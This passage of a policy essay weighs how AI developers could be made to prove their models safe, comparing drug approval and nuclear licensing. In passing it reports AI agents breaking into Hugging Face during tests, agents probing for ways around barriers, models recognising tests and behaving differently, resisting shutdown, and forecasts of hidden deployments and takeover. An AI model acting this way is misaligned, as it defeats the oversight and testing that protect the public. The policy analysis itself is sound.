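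Proponents can change their standards as well. "Loss of control" once usually meant that humanity would never regain control, and now it can mean a week in which a company didn't know what its agents were doing. Both are worth worrying about, but evidence of a temporary lapse isn't proof of a permanent loss of control.

Some proponents have given dates. Cotra expects that agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company by about February 2027. In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to take over the whole internet sometime between March and September 2027, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Both predictions are about what AI could do, so the absence of a takeover wouldn't refute them. Cotra and Amodei should say which test results would refute their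 predictions.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shows that someone can doubt the evidence and still support regulation. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he pointed out that OpenAI had disabled the safeguards, and that the system was following instructions and had formed no goal of its own. He also repeated one engineer's remark that OpenAI's account read like marketing. He still called the breach a wake-up call and asked for a slowdown or a pause, along with clear liability for the companies.

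### What developers' warnings are worth

Courts often give extra weight to a statement that damages the person who makes it. Anthropic appeared to make such a statement on October 26, when it published its filing to sell shares. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the public filing repeats the draft's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also wrote that its models could "resist shutdown" and that it couldn't guarantee its safeguards would be adequate.

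Companies have to disclose risks to investors, and a long list protects them if something goes wrong. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common. The list in Anthropic's IPO filing is longer than most. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to people other than investors.

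AI companies can also benefit commercially from warning about AI's dangers. After Anthropic reported an AI-driven cyberattack in 2025, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused such companies of using questionable studies to frighten legislators into rules that would shut out open models. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* also reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, made a similar accusation. The critics have interests too. Meta had released open models, and after the Hugging Face breach Nvidia organized an alliance of more than 40 companies and other groups to promote open technology as a defense. Platformer regards that alliance mostly as lobbying.

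By Bayes's theorem, a company's warning is weak evidence of danger if the company would have published it whether or not the danger was real. That applies to much of the filing. It applies less to an estimate from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, because no securities law required him to publish it. He wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. But people with such fears are more likely to take such jobs, which weakens his estimate as evidence.

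Reports of specific incidents are better evidence than general warnings, because they embarrass the company involved and other people can check them. AI and Academia's *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* reasonably complained in July that the story came only from sources with a stake in it and made OpenAI look impressive. By the end of August, Hugging Face had published its own account, METR had read the transcripts, and AISI had seen similar behavior in models it didn't make.

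Whatever Anthropic's motives for its warnings, a company that tells investors its technology might threaten humanity can't reasonably tell a regulator that there is no concern to address. Khlaaf wants developers to act on what they say they believe. When she worked at OpenAI, she told colleagues who expected AI to escape human control that they should support regulation as strict as that for nuclear power, though she didn't share that expectation.

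## Putting the burden on the maker: the drug approval model

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the drug stays off the market. People who want AI developers to have the same duty often call for an "FDA for AI", but some plans called that put no burden of proof on the developer.

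### How the burden moved to drug makers

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI models, says the company's laboratory had checked the drug's flavor, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The product contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people.

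Selling an untested drug broke no law. According to EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths*, the FDA could legally retrieve the product only because an "elixir" had to contain alcohol and this one didn't. The official notice of the case, the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*, records a guilty plea and a fine of $16,800. Congress had been arguing over a new drug law for years, and Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the deaths hastened its passage.

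The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a manufacturer to file reports of its safety tests before selling a new drug. Officials had to refuse the application if the tests showed the drug was unsafe, if they failed to show it was safe, or if there was too little information to tell. The manufacturer therefore had the burden of persuasion. But an application took effect on the 60th day after filing unless the agency stepped in, and the agency could extend that deadline only to 180 days. The FDA now describes the Act as making manufacturers prove safety, but a drug with weak evidence could go on sale if the agency didn't act in time.

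Thalidomide exposed this weakness. Canada and 20 European and African countries had approved the sedative, which doctors widely prescribed for morning sickness. Clarke, in *50 Years Ago*, describes how Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, found the company's safety data incomplete and refused to give in to pressure. In 1961 doctors began to link the drug to severe birth defects, and thousands of European children were born with shortened or missing limbs. If Kelsey had let the deadline pass, American pharmacies could have sold the drug too.

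The *Drug Amendments of 1962* reversed the default. Since then a company has needed the agency's approval to sell a new drug, and if officials miss their 180-day deadline, the drug stays off the market. The company must also provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which the amendments define as adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. This standard of proof specifies the kind of study required but not how probable the conclusion must be.

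### What a company has to show

The company pays for the studies and has the burden of proof at every step. The sizes in the table come from the FDA, MSD Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet* and *Clinical Trials 101*, which differ a little on phases 2 and 3.

| Step | What the company must show | Typical size | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for human trials | Laboratory and animal tests justify giving the drug to people | No human participants | |
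| Phase 1 | The drug is safe enough to continue, and at what dose | 20 to 80 healthy volunteers | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | It seems to work, with tolerable side effects | Up to several hundred patients | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | It benefits a specific group of patients | 300 to 3,000 patients | 25–30% |
| Application | All the evidence together supports the use on the label | Review of about 6 to 12 months | |
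| After sale | New evidence hasn't undermined the approval | Often several thousand patients in further trials | |

Multiplying the three shares gives about 6 or 7 percent, so more than nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail before the FDA receives an application for approval.

Even a large trial can miss a rare danger. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take the drug has a 74 percent chance of seeing no cases. The 1962 law therefore makes companies keep records and report what happens after sale. The agency must withdraw its approval if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe, or merely that its safety is no longer established. If the danger is imminent, the government can suspend sales at once and hold a hearing afterward.

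A drug need only be safe and effective under the conditions of use on its label, not harmless. In practice, this means weighing its benefits against its risks for particular patients. In 1998, for example, the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep pregnant women from taking it. The drug was as dangerous as ever, but these patients had more to gain from it than people who wanted a sedative. Drug law thus sets a far lower standard than Yampolskiy's, which requires safety in every field and for any length of use.

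### What the delay costs

The three phases take about seven years in total by the MSD Manuals' figures, and the FDA's review adds at most a year. If a drug would save 5,000 lives a year, each year of testing means 5,000 deaths that the drug would have prevented. Critics add that officials have a personal reason to be too cautious, because the public blames them for approving a bad drug but seldom notices the patients who died waiting for a good one.

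The best-known evidence comes from a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman. He found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the amendments, and he blamed the amendments for the drop.

Defenders of the law reply that many of the lost drugs would not have worked. The FDA reviewed the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 and found that about a third were ineffective. That explains only part of Peltzman's result. Suppose 100 new drugs a year reached the market before 1962 and about 67 of them worked. If fewer than 50 a year arrived afterward, patients lost at least a quarter of the useful drugs, even if all the later ones worked. But the law may not have caused the whole decline. Thorstad's figures show that the number of new drugs per research dollar kept falling for decades, so the easier discoveries may have been running out.

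Testing also produces knowledge that nobody would otherwise pay for. Without the trials, doctors wouldn't know which drug would save the 5,000 lives. The AI Now Institute (2024) argues that the drug industry was largely opaque until the FDA made companies research and document their products, and that AI is similarly opaque.

The agency also adjusts the length of the delay to the disease. Under pressure from AIDS patients, it created an accelerated route in 1992 for drugs against serious illnesses. A company on this route can sell a drug based on earlier, weaker signs of benefit, as long as it later confirms them. For AI, the debate so far has mostly been over whether the delay should be one month or three.

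### Proposals for an FDA for AI

In 2023, Gary Marcus asked the U.S. Senate for "preflight testing" of AI models before large-scale release. His article *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* explains that he wanted the tests to be mandatory, transparent and independent, perhaps with an FDA-style analysis of costs and benefits. That year, in a passage the AI Now Institute quotes, Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested requiring a government license to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. In Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?*, researchers who studied the FDA for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, stressed that the agency's rules put the burden of proof on the developer and do more than require transparency.

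*Certified Safe* sets out the most detailed version, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft:

1. Before training a model above some large threshold of computing power, the developer describes it, estimates how its abilities will progress, and shows that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. Training can't start until the regulator authorizes it.
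2. During training, the regulator lists what the model must satisfy before release, and the developer plans an experiment for each item.
3. After training, the developer performs the experiments and the regulator checks them.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator states where and how the developer may deploy it and which safeguards must continue.

The paper gives several reasons why this could work. Developers follow a fairly standard process, very few models cost enough to need review, and the regulator would learn things that only the developer knows. It also lists serious obstacles. A developer might use a model internally without permission. Nobody has a complete list of requirements that would guarantee a model is ready, or reliable experiments to show that a model meets each one. The computing threshold might cover harmless models, and the paperwork might slow American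 companies.

The missing list and the missing experiments are the most serious of these. Drug law can require "substantial evidence" because researchers already know how to run a controlled trial. If a law required the same of AI developers before anyone agreed on the tests, it would either stop every model or let officials approve whatever they liked.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A drug company proposes a use and tests the drug for it. A general-purpose model has no single use, and so no single benefit to weigh against the risk. The same system can write a recipe, find a flaw in a bank's software or advise a chemist. Drugs have a milder version of this problem, because doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses that aren't on its label. The best remedy is probably to approve a stated deployment, with its users and safeguards, rather than the model in general. A safety case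 also covers a stated deployment.

Weighing benefits against risks is also easier to justify for drugs because the patient usually gets both. The 1962 law made consent a condition of testing drugs on people, with some exceptions. When a company releases an AI model that could help terrorists, its customers benefit, but other people may be harmed. An approval system for AI would have to give more weight to people who never chose to use the product.

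AI testing also has no agreed endpoint. A drug trial can count how many patients survive, but nobody can run a trial that waits for a catastrophe, so testers have to measure something else and infer the danger from it. Drug regulators also use indirect measures, as when they approve a medicine because it lowers blood pressure, but earlier studies have linked blood pressure to strokes. No comparable studies link a model's test scores to catastrophes.

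Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that hacking is an exception, because a model either exploits a software flaw or doesn't. This is a good reason to start with hacking, but such a test measures only what a model can do. The break-ins of July 2026 also raised the question of what a model will do without permission. That is harder to test because a model, unlike a drug, may recognize a test and behave differently during it. One reply to Marcus's essay compared this to Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

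An approved drug also stays the same. The company must tell the FDA what is in it and how the factory makes it, so officials know what they are approving. Just Security points out that a model's behavior depends on later training, on how people prompt it (sometimes maliciously) and on the other systems it connects to. A regulator could require new tests after major changes, but only if the developer still controls the model. In 1937 FDA inspectors could go from town to town collecting bottles of the elixir. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anybody can copy them, so withdrawing the model is nearly impossible. Such a model therefore needs stronger proof before release than one that runs only on the developer's computers.

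AI models and drugs can both do harm before they are sold. A rival government could steal a model's weights from the laboratory, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own tests. A rule that applied only at the point of sale would come too late in both cases. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about 20,000 American patients took thalidomide in an unregulated clinical trial, although the FDA had not approved it for sale. That is why the 1962 law let the government set conditions for human trials.

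The conditions for starting a drug trial are looser than those for approval. A company needs animal tests good enough to justify a small trial, and it must supply more proof as more people take the drug. The same approach would suit AI. A developer might need only a plan and good security before training, some test results before letting agents use the internet, and much stronger evidence before public release.

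### The White House and "an FDA drug"

The idea reached the White House in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic held back a model called Mythos because of its hacking ability. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, describes a May 4 New York Times report that the administration was considering an executive order on reviewing new models before release, though the review wouldn't necessarily have blocked a model's release.

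On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went further, saying that models that might create vulnerabilities should come out "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Taken literally, this would have put the burden of proof on the developer and made "no release" the default.

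The draft order did neither. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes a leaked copy, under which the government would have had access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch, but only if companies volunteered. A clause ruled out mandatory licensing. Even so, President Trump postponed the signing on May 21, a few hours before the ceremony. He said the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Görgen cites a Washington Post report that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had each spoken to Trump since the previous evening.

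Trump signed a revised version on June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the National Security Agency to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and to decide which models count as "covered". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order repeats that nothing in the section containing these provisions authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

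The order is weaker than the 1938 Act. Under the Act, a drug went through if officials did nothing for 60 days, but they could refuse it. Under the order, officials have no power to refuse, even if they find a serious danger within 30 days. The review is also voluntary, so, as Just Security observes, it can't bind a developer that doesn't want to cooperate.

The government could still stop a model by other means. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports that in the two months after the order, the government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and that the White House planned to keep the review framework secret. Drug companies know what they have to show and can appeal a refusal in court, whereas officials could put pressure on AI developers without publishing any standard. Passing such a review would not show the public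 that a model was safe.

Some developers asked for stricter rules. On June 10 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory testing and for legal power to block or reverse the release of models that fail, according to Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*. He took aviation as his model. (A draft bill that Anthropic later circulated would make officials ask a federal judge to suspend a dangerous model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which is roughly the opposite of drug approval.)

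### Hassabis's standards body

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). It proposes a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would provide most of the new body's money, and independent technical experts would sit on its board.

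At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI supported Hassabis's plan within a day and that Musk called it a good starting point. Marcus was delighted. TechCentral also notes that the plan's largest gap is Hassabis's failure to explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

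The voluntary stage would leave the burden where Trump's order left it. The mandatory stage would change the default, as Congress did in 1962, but it would not necessarily give developers the same burden as drug companies. A drug company has to design and pay for studies that show its product is safe. Hassabis would have the standards body design the tests, with developers' advice at first. A developer might pass just because those tests found nothing wrong, which proves little if they often miss dangers. He also doesn't specify what happens if 30 days is too short or the results are unclear, whereas a drug company has to wait by law in either case.

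## Putting the burden on the applicant: the nuclear licensing model

A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor in the United States must first persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the plant will be safe. In one respect this is a better model for AI than drug approval, because a serious reactor accident would mostly harm neighbors who never chose the risk. Nuclear law lets those neighbors formally object, but they must then meet a burden of proof of their own.

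### What the company must show

The NRC's *Burden of proof* rule puts the burden on "the applicant or the proponent of an order" unless the official in charge of the case decides otherwise. A company must therefore prove its case to get a license before it can run a plant. Once the plant is licensed, anyone who wants it ordered to shut down, including the agency's own staff, has to justify the order.

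The Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance of operating license* lists what the commission must find before a new plant can start:

1. The company has substantially finished building the plant, as its permit requires.
2. The plant will operate as the application and the rules describe.
3. There is "reasonable assurance" that it can operate without endangering public health and safety, and that it will follow the rules.
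4. The company is technically and financially qualified, although the Code of Federal Regulations excuses electric utilities from the financial part.
5. It has met the requirements for accident insurance.
6. The license will not harm national defense or public health and safety.

The central requirement on the list is "reasonable assurance," which has no number attached. It depends on technical judgment in each case, and compliance with the agency's detailed rules is strong evidence of it. The company must prove reasonable assurance by a preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary civil standard. This means showing that the plant more likely than not meets a demanding safety requirement, so the commission can't license a plant just because it is 51 percent likely to be safe.

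### What an objector must show

Federal law entitles anyone whose interests a license may affect to ask for a hearing. To get one, they must submit a "contention", a specific challenge to the application. The U.S. Court of Appeals explained in *Beyond Nuclear v. NRC* (2024) that they must show that the issue matters to the license and that there is a genuine dispute about it. They must also explain the basis for the challenge, stay within the scope of the case, and identify the facts or expert opinions they rely on.

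The company has to answer only after that. In legal terms, the objector has a burden of production and the company has the burden of persuasion. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Burden of proof* (2010) states this division for certain hearings on spent fuel. The applicant bears the "risk of non-persuasion", and whoever wants a full hearing must show that there should be one.

The division of the burden between applicants and objectors took time to develop. Grandey (1974), in *Public Intervention in Administrative Licensing and the Burden of Proof*, found that neither agencies nor courts had settled it. Hearings grew longer after the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. According to a 2013 memo from the NRC, the agency then began to require objectors to provide supporting facts or expert opinion, to "prevent intervention abuses".

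### The dispute over Oyster Creek

Oyster Creek, in New Jersey, was the oldest operating commercial nuclear plant in the United States, and its license was due to expire on April 9, 2009. In July 2005 the plant's owner, AmerGen, applied to renew it for another 20 years. To renew a license, a company must give reasonable assurance that it can manage the effects of the plant's aging.

The problem at Oyster Creek was rust in the steel shell that surrounds the reactor. The shell is about 100 feet tall and is meant to contain radioactive material if a cooling pipe breaks. In the 1980s the plant's operators discovered that water had leaked into the sand around its base, and the wet sand had corroded the steel. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Initial Decision* (2007), one patch had lost about 0.35 inch from a wall designed to be 1.154 inches thick. The operators removed the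 sand, coated the steel with epoxy and concluded that the corrosion had stopped.

The case then went through these steps:

1. In November 2005, six citizens' groups objected that the company had no plans to keep measuring the shell's thickness with ultrasound. The licensing board, which hears such cases for the NRC, accepted a narrower version of the objection.
2. In April 2006 the company promised periodic measurements. The board declared the objection moot but, as one of the groups, NIRS, reported, it didn't dismiss the case for another 20 days, so that the groups could file a new one.
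3. The groups attacked the new measurement plan on seven grounds. The board accepted one, that the measurements would be too infrequent. It rejected the other six, mostly because the groups were relying on information they could have used earlier.
4. In September 2007 the board held a two-day hearing, with 15 witnesses for the company, five from the NRC's staff and one for the groups.
5. In December the board decided for the company. The commissioners upheld the decision in 2009, and a federal court rejected the groups' appeal in the Third Circuit's *New Jersey Environmental Federation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011).

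The board compared the shell's spare thickness with the amount that corrosion could remove between measurements. The shell had to average at least 0.736 inch thick, and its thinnest region averaged 0.800 inch, which left a margin of 0.064 inch. The board thought that further corrosion was unlikely, but that if it happened, it would remove at most 0.0035 inch a year. The company planned to measure every four years, so by the board's estimate the shell could lose no more than 0.014 inch between measurements. At that rate, it would take about 18 years to use up the margin.

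The groups argued that reasonable assurance should mean 95 percent confidence. In its *Memorandum and Order*, the NRC replied that the phrase doesn't correspond to any percentage. It also explained that once an objector makes a *prima facie* case, meaning one strong enough to succeed if unanswered, the company must rebut it.

The commissioners were strict about what counted as such a case. The groups pointed out that a trough for catching leaks had deteriorated in the past, and said the company should have to show it wouldn't happen again. The commissioners replied that the groups had offered no case about the future, so the company had nothing to answer. That seems too harsh, since past deterioration is some evidence of future deterioration, even though the operators had repaired the trough. The groups also suggested that the shell might be rusting from the inside, because this had happened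 at other plants. The board said the argument came too late and was also speculation, without evidence of such rust at Oyster Creek.

In 2008, while the appeal was pending, an inspection found a blister in the epoxy with rust underneath. The company calculated that the steel there had lost about 0.0034 inch since the coating was applied in 1992. The board had been too confident that no corrosion would occur, but the loss over 16 years was less than its worst-case estimate for a single year. A wide safety margin protects the public even when some of the regulator's predictions are wrong.

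The groups lost, yet the company went from planning no measurements of that region to taking them every four years. The agency's staff were reviewing the application at the same time, so their review may also have contributed to the change.

Under similar rules for AI, an objector would need evidence about the model that the company wanted to release. Arguing that another company's model had misbehaved, or submitting a scenario such as *AI 2027*, wouldn't be enough. The rules would also have to define who could object. A reactor mainly threatens the people who live near it, but a model that could cause human extinction threatens everyone, so distance wouldn't help decide who has an interest in the case.

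### Permission to build and permission to operate

In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, permitted a company to build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. Several unions objected that the reactor would endanger their members, as *Atomic Energy Law* recounts. The company hadn't yet shown that the finished reactor would be safe to run, and an appeals court canceled the permit.

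In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the reactor's construction permit. The Court held that Congress had intended two decisions with different requirements, one on building a reactor and one on operating it. These correspond roughly to decisions about training an AI model and deploying it.

| Decision | What the reactor company had to show | A possible equivalent for AI |
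|---|---|---|
| Whether to build or train | Reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at that site without undue risk | Before training, adequate security and a plan for finding and containing dangerous abilities |
| Whether to operate or deploy | That the actual reactor would adequately protect the public | Before deployment, evidence about the finished model |

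Splitting approval into two decisions makes sense when the best evidence is available only after the system is built. This applies even more to AI than to reactors, because engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behavior from its design, while developers discover many of a model's abilities only by testing it.

An AI model can do harm before its release, unlike a half-built reactor, which has no fuel and can't melt down. AI licensing would therefore need a third decision, comparable to the decision to load fuel, before a developer lets a new model run code or use the internet inside the company.

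Permission to build can also make it hard to refuse permission to operate. In a dissent in the 1961 case, Justice William O. Douglas warned that once the company had invested millions, momentum would be on its side. The commission later licensed the reactor, known as Fermi 1. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The accident shows that a reactor can pass both stages and still fail in a way its designers hadn't prevented, though it doesn't prove that the investment swayed the commission. A developer that has spent billions of dollars on a training run would put a regulator under similar pressure, so the regulator should say before training begins which test results would rule out deployment.

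Today a company can also apply for both permissions at once. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance of combined licenses* requires reasonable assurance, before construction, that the company will build and run the plant as the license specifies. This works for a design that engineers already understand in detail, but it would suit AI badly because nobody can specify in advance everything a new model will be able to do.

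### How a company shows that a reactor is safe

Nuclear engineers traditionally start from design-basis accidents, which are specific emergencies that the plant must survive. At Oyster Creek, one of these was an earthquake striking while the reactor was shut down, a full pool of water pressed on the steel shell, and the pressure inside the shell was lower than outside. The shell had to withstand twice the stress that this would cause. The company had to show that the plant could survive a list of severe events with a margin for error. It didn't have to show that the plant could survive anything at all, which would have been a devil's proof.

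The list may be incomplete, so engineers add layers of defense, each meant to protect the public if the others fail. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, thick steel encloses the tubes and the cooling water, and a containment structure encloses the whole reactor. Emergency pumps can replace lost water, and local authorities plan how to evacuate people living nearby.

Since the 1970s, engineers have also used probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often the layers would all fail. They start with an event such as a broken pipe and trace what happens if each safety system works or fails. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment fails one time in 10 after that. The fuel would melt about once in 100,000 years, and a large release of radioactive material would occur about once in a million years. Engineers repeat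 this for many sequences of events and add up the results.

The multiplication is the same as in Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, and it can go wrong in similar ways. For example, one event may defeat several layers at once. If an earthquake that comes once in 10,000 years would break the pipe, the pumps and the containment, large releases would be about 100 times as frequent as calculated. Something like this happened at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, when an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

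The record is also a reason for some caution about the estimates. The world's power reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had major meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, while the NRC's objective is no more than one per 10,000. The comparison is a little unfair to American plants, since Chernobyl had a much more dangerous design.

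### The 1986 safety goal in numbers

In 1986 the NRC said how safe it thought reactors should be. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the added risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. About 5 Americans in 10,000 die in accidents each year, so the goal is:

0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5/10,000,000

That is 1 in 2 million per year. A similar goal covers cancer deaths among people living within 10 miles of a plant. About 2 in 1,000 Americans die of cancer each year, so the limit, 0.1 percent of that rate, is 1 in 500,000 per year.

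Suppose a plant would have a large release once in 100,000 years, and each release would kill 3 percent of the people living within a mile. Each neighbor's annual risk of being killed this way is 0.03 × 1/100,000, or 3 in 10 million, which meets the first goal.

The 0.1 percent figure was a judgment about how much risk the public should have to accept. The commission uses the goal to guide its rules, not as a test each plant must pass, partly because the estimates are so uncertain. Even with decades of data on pumps and valves, it relies on reasonable assurance when deciding whether to grant a license.

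AI would fall far short of this goal. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent estimate for human extinction from AI is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or roughly 100 times the limit for a reactor's neighbors. The comparison is imperfect because the goal applies to a single plant, while the forecast covers all AI and is a judgment that nobody has been able to check against failures. But the goal considers only the risk to each individual, not how many people would die at once, so there is a good case for a stricter limit for AI.

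### How well the model fits AI

People who compare AI to nuclear power want different things. Heidy Khlaaf used the comparison to describe how strict the rules should be. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That agency inspects nuclear sites, mainly to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons, but leaves the licensing of power plants to national regulators. A proposal for an "IAEA for AI" therefore leaves open whether developers would need anyone's permission.

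The main weakness of the comparison is that reactor safety rests on physics that AI safety lacks. Engineers know how much heat the fuel will produce after a reactor shuts down, and therefore how much water they need to cool it. Nobody can use a model's size and training data to calculate the most harm it could do. The board at Oyster Creek could work out a maximum rate at which steel rusts, and so could conclude that a measurement every four years was enough. An AI regulator would need a similar maximum for how much more dangerous a model could become between tests, but a developer can make a model more dangerous in a day by giving it a new tool.

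Failure data are also scarce for frontier models, because developers replace them within months. The same kind of valve may serve for decades in dozens of nuclear plants, so engineers learn how often it sticks. Some AI agents in the incidents of 2026 also looked for ways around the barriers they met. Layers of defense that would fail independently in a reactor might fail together against a system that was searching for their weaknesses.

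Regulators could still license frontier AI, even though these differences rule out a trustworthy risk assessment today. The Atomic Energy Commission had licensed reactors for nearly 20 years before the first full probabilistic assessment of their risks appeared in 1975. It made up for what it didn't know by requiring containment, wide safety margins and a good distance from cities. An AI regulator could similarly require strong security and limited access until it knew more. But it would have to admit that it was relying on caution and didn't know whether the risk was below 1 in 2 million.

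### Whether strict licensing cost lives

Critics say that nuclear regulators have prevented accidents but done great harm, because utilities that couldn't build reactors burned coal instead. Our World in Data, a research website, estimates that coal kills about 25 people for every terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution. Gas kills about 3 and nuclear power about 0.03, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so each year of delay leads to about 200 deaths if coal supplies that electricity instead, or a little over 20 if gas does.

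Suppose that a year of extra review reduces the chance of an accident that would eventually kill 4,000 people, a common estimate of Chernobyl's death toll. To save 200 lives on average, the review would have to lower the plant's lifetime chance of such an accident by 5 percentage points. But a plant that meets the NRC's objective has only about a 0.6 percent chance of any meltdown in 60 years. The extra year would therefore cause far more deaths than it could prevent if the alternative is coal, but almost none if the alternative is wind or solar power.

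It is harder to show that licensing kept reactors from being built. Electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected after the early 1970s, and high interest rates made large plants expensive. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, got their license in 2012, less than four years after the company applied. The first entered service in 2023. Construction took up most of the time between application and service, though strict rules can also slow construction.

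Evidence from Germany is clearer about deaths but less relevant to licensing. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that closing reactors after Fukushima caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. But politicians chose to close those plants, and no regulator had found that the owners failed to prove them safe.

The critics' best point is that a licensing agency compares a reactor with a safe reactor, when it should also compare it with the power source people will use instead, such as coal. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it ignored the patients whom a delayed model might have helped. But there is less evidence about those patients than about the people coal has harmed, and the worst AI catastrophe would be far larger than any reactor accident.

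### The 2025 order to speed up licensing

In May 2025, President Trump sided with the critics in Executive Order 14300, accusing the NRC of guarding against remote risks without regard for the cost. He ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations by November 23, 2026. It was to decide future applications to build and operate a reactor within 18 months, and applications to keep an existing one running within a year. The NRC considered the work urgent enough to continue during a lapse in government funding, according to a notice on its website.

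The deadlines change the schedule but leave the burden of proof on the applicant. If the agency is late, it loses some of the fees it can charge the applicant, but unlike drug applications under the 1938 Act, the application doesn't take effect automatically.

Other parts of the order affect what a company must prove. The agency must reconsider its assumption that even tiny doses of radiation do some harm. It must also create a faster route for designs that the Defense Department or the Energy Department has already tested, and it must not re-examine risks those departments have addressed. In effect, an earlier test creates a presumption of safety. That is reasonable if the test was thorough and the conditions are the same, but a reactor that has worked on a remote government site may pose different risks near a town. The order also requires the agency to streamline public hearings, which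 could make the objector's burden heavier even if the company's stays the same.

The most important new licensing rules to appear by mid-2026 kept the old safety standard. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, known as Part 53, gives companies an optional alternative to rules written mainly for water-cooled reactors. It lets them rely more on risk assessment and less on detailed technical requirements. But in July 2026 Part 53 still required reasonable assurance that a plant would not endanger the public, in almost the same words as the older rule. The NRC had proposed Part 53 in response to a law that predated Trump's order, so the new rules were not purely a product of that order. In proposing them, the NRC aimed to keep new plants as safe as existing ones.

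A company can therefore still be denied a license for failing to prove its case, but the standard may become easier to meet even if its wording stays the same. "Reasonable assurance" depends on the judgment of regulators, who now work to tight deadlines under a president who has told them they are too cautious. In June 2025 he also dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson. An AI licensing law with an equally flexible standard would face the same problem. Legislators who wanted the standard to survive a change of government would have to protect the regulator's independence and require it to publish the evidence behind each approval.

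## Writing and judging a case that an AI system is safe

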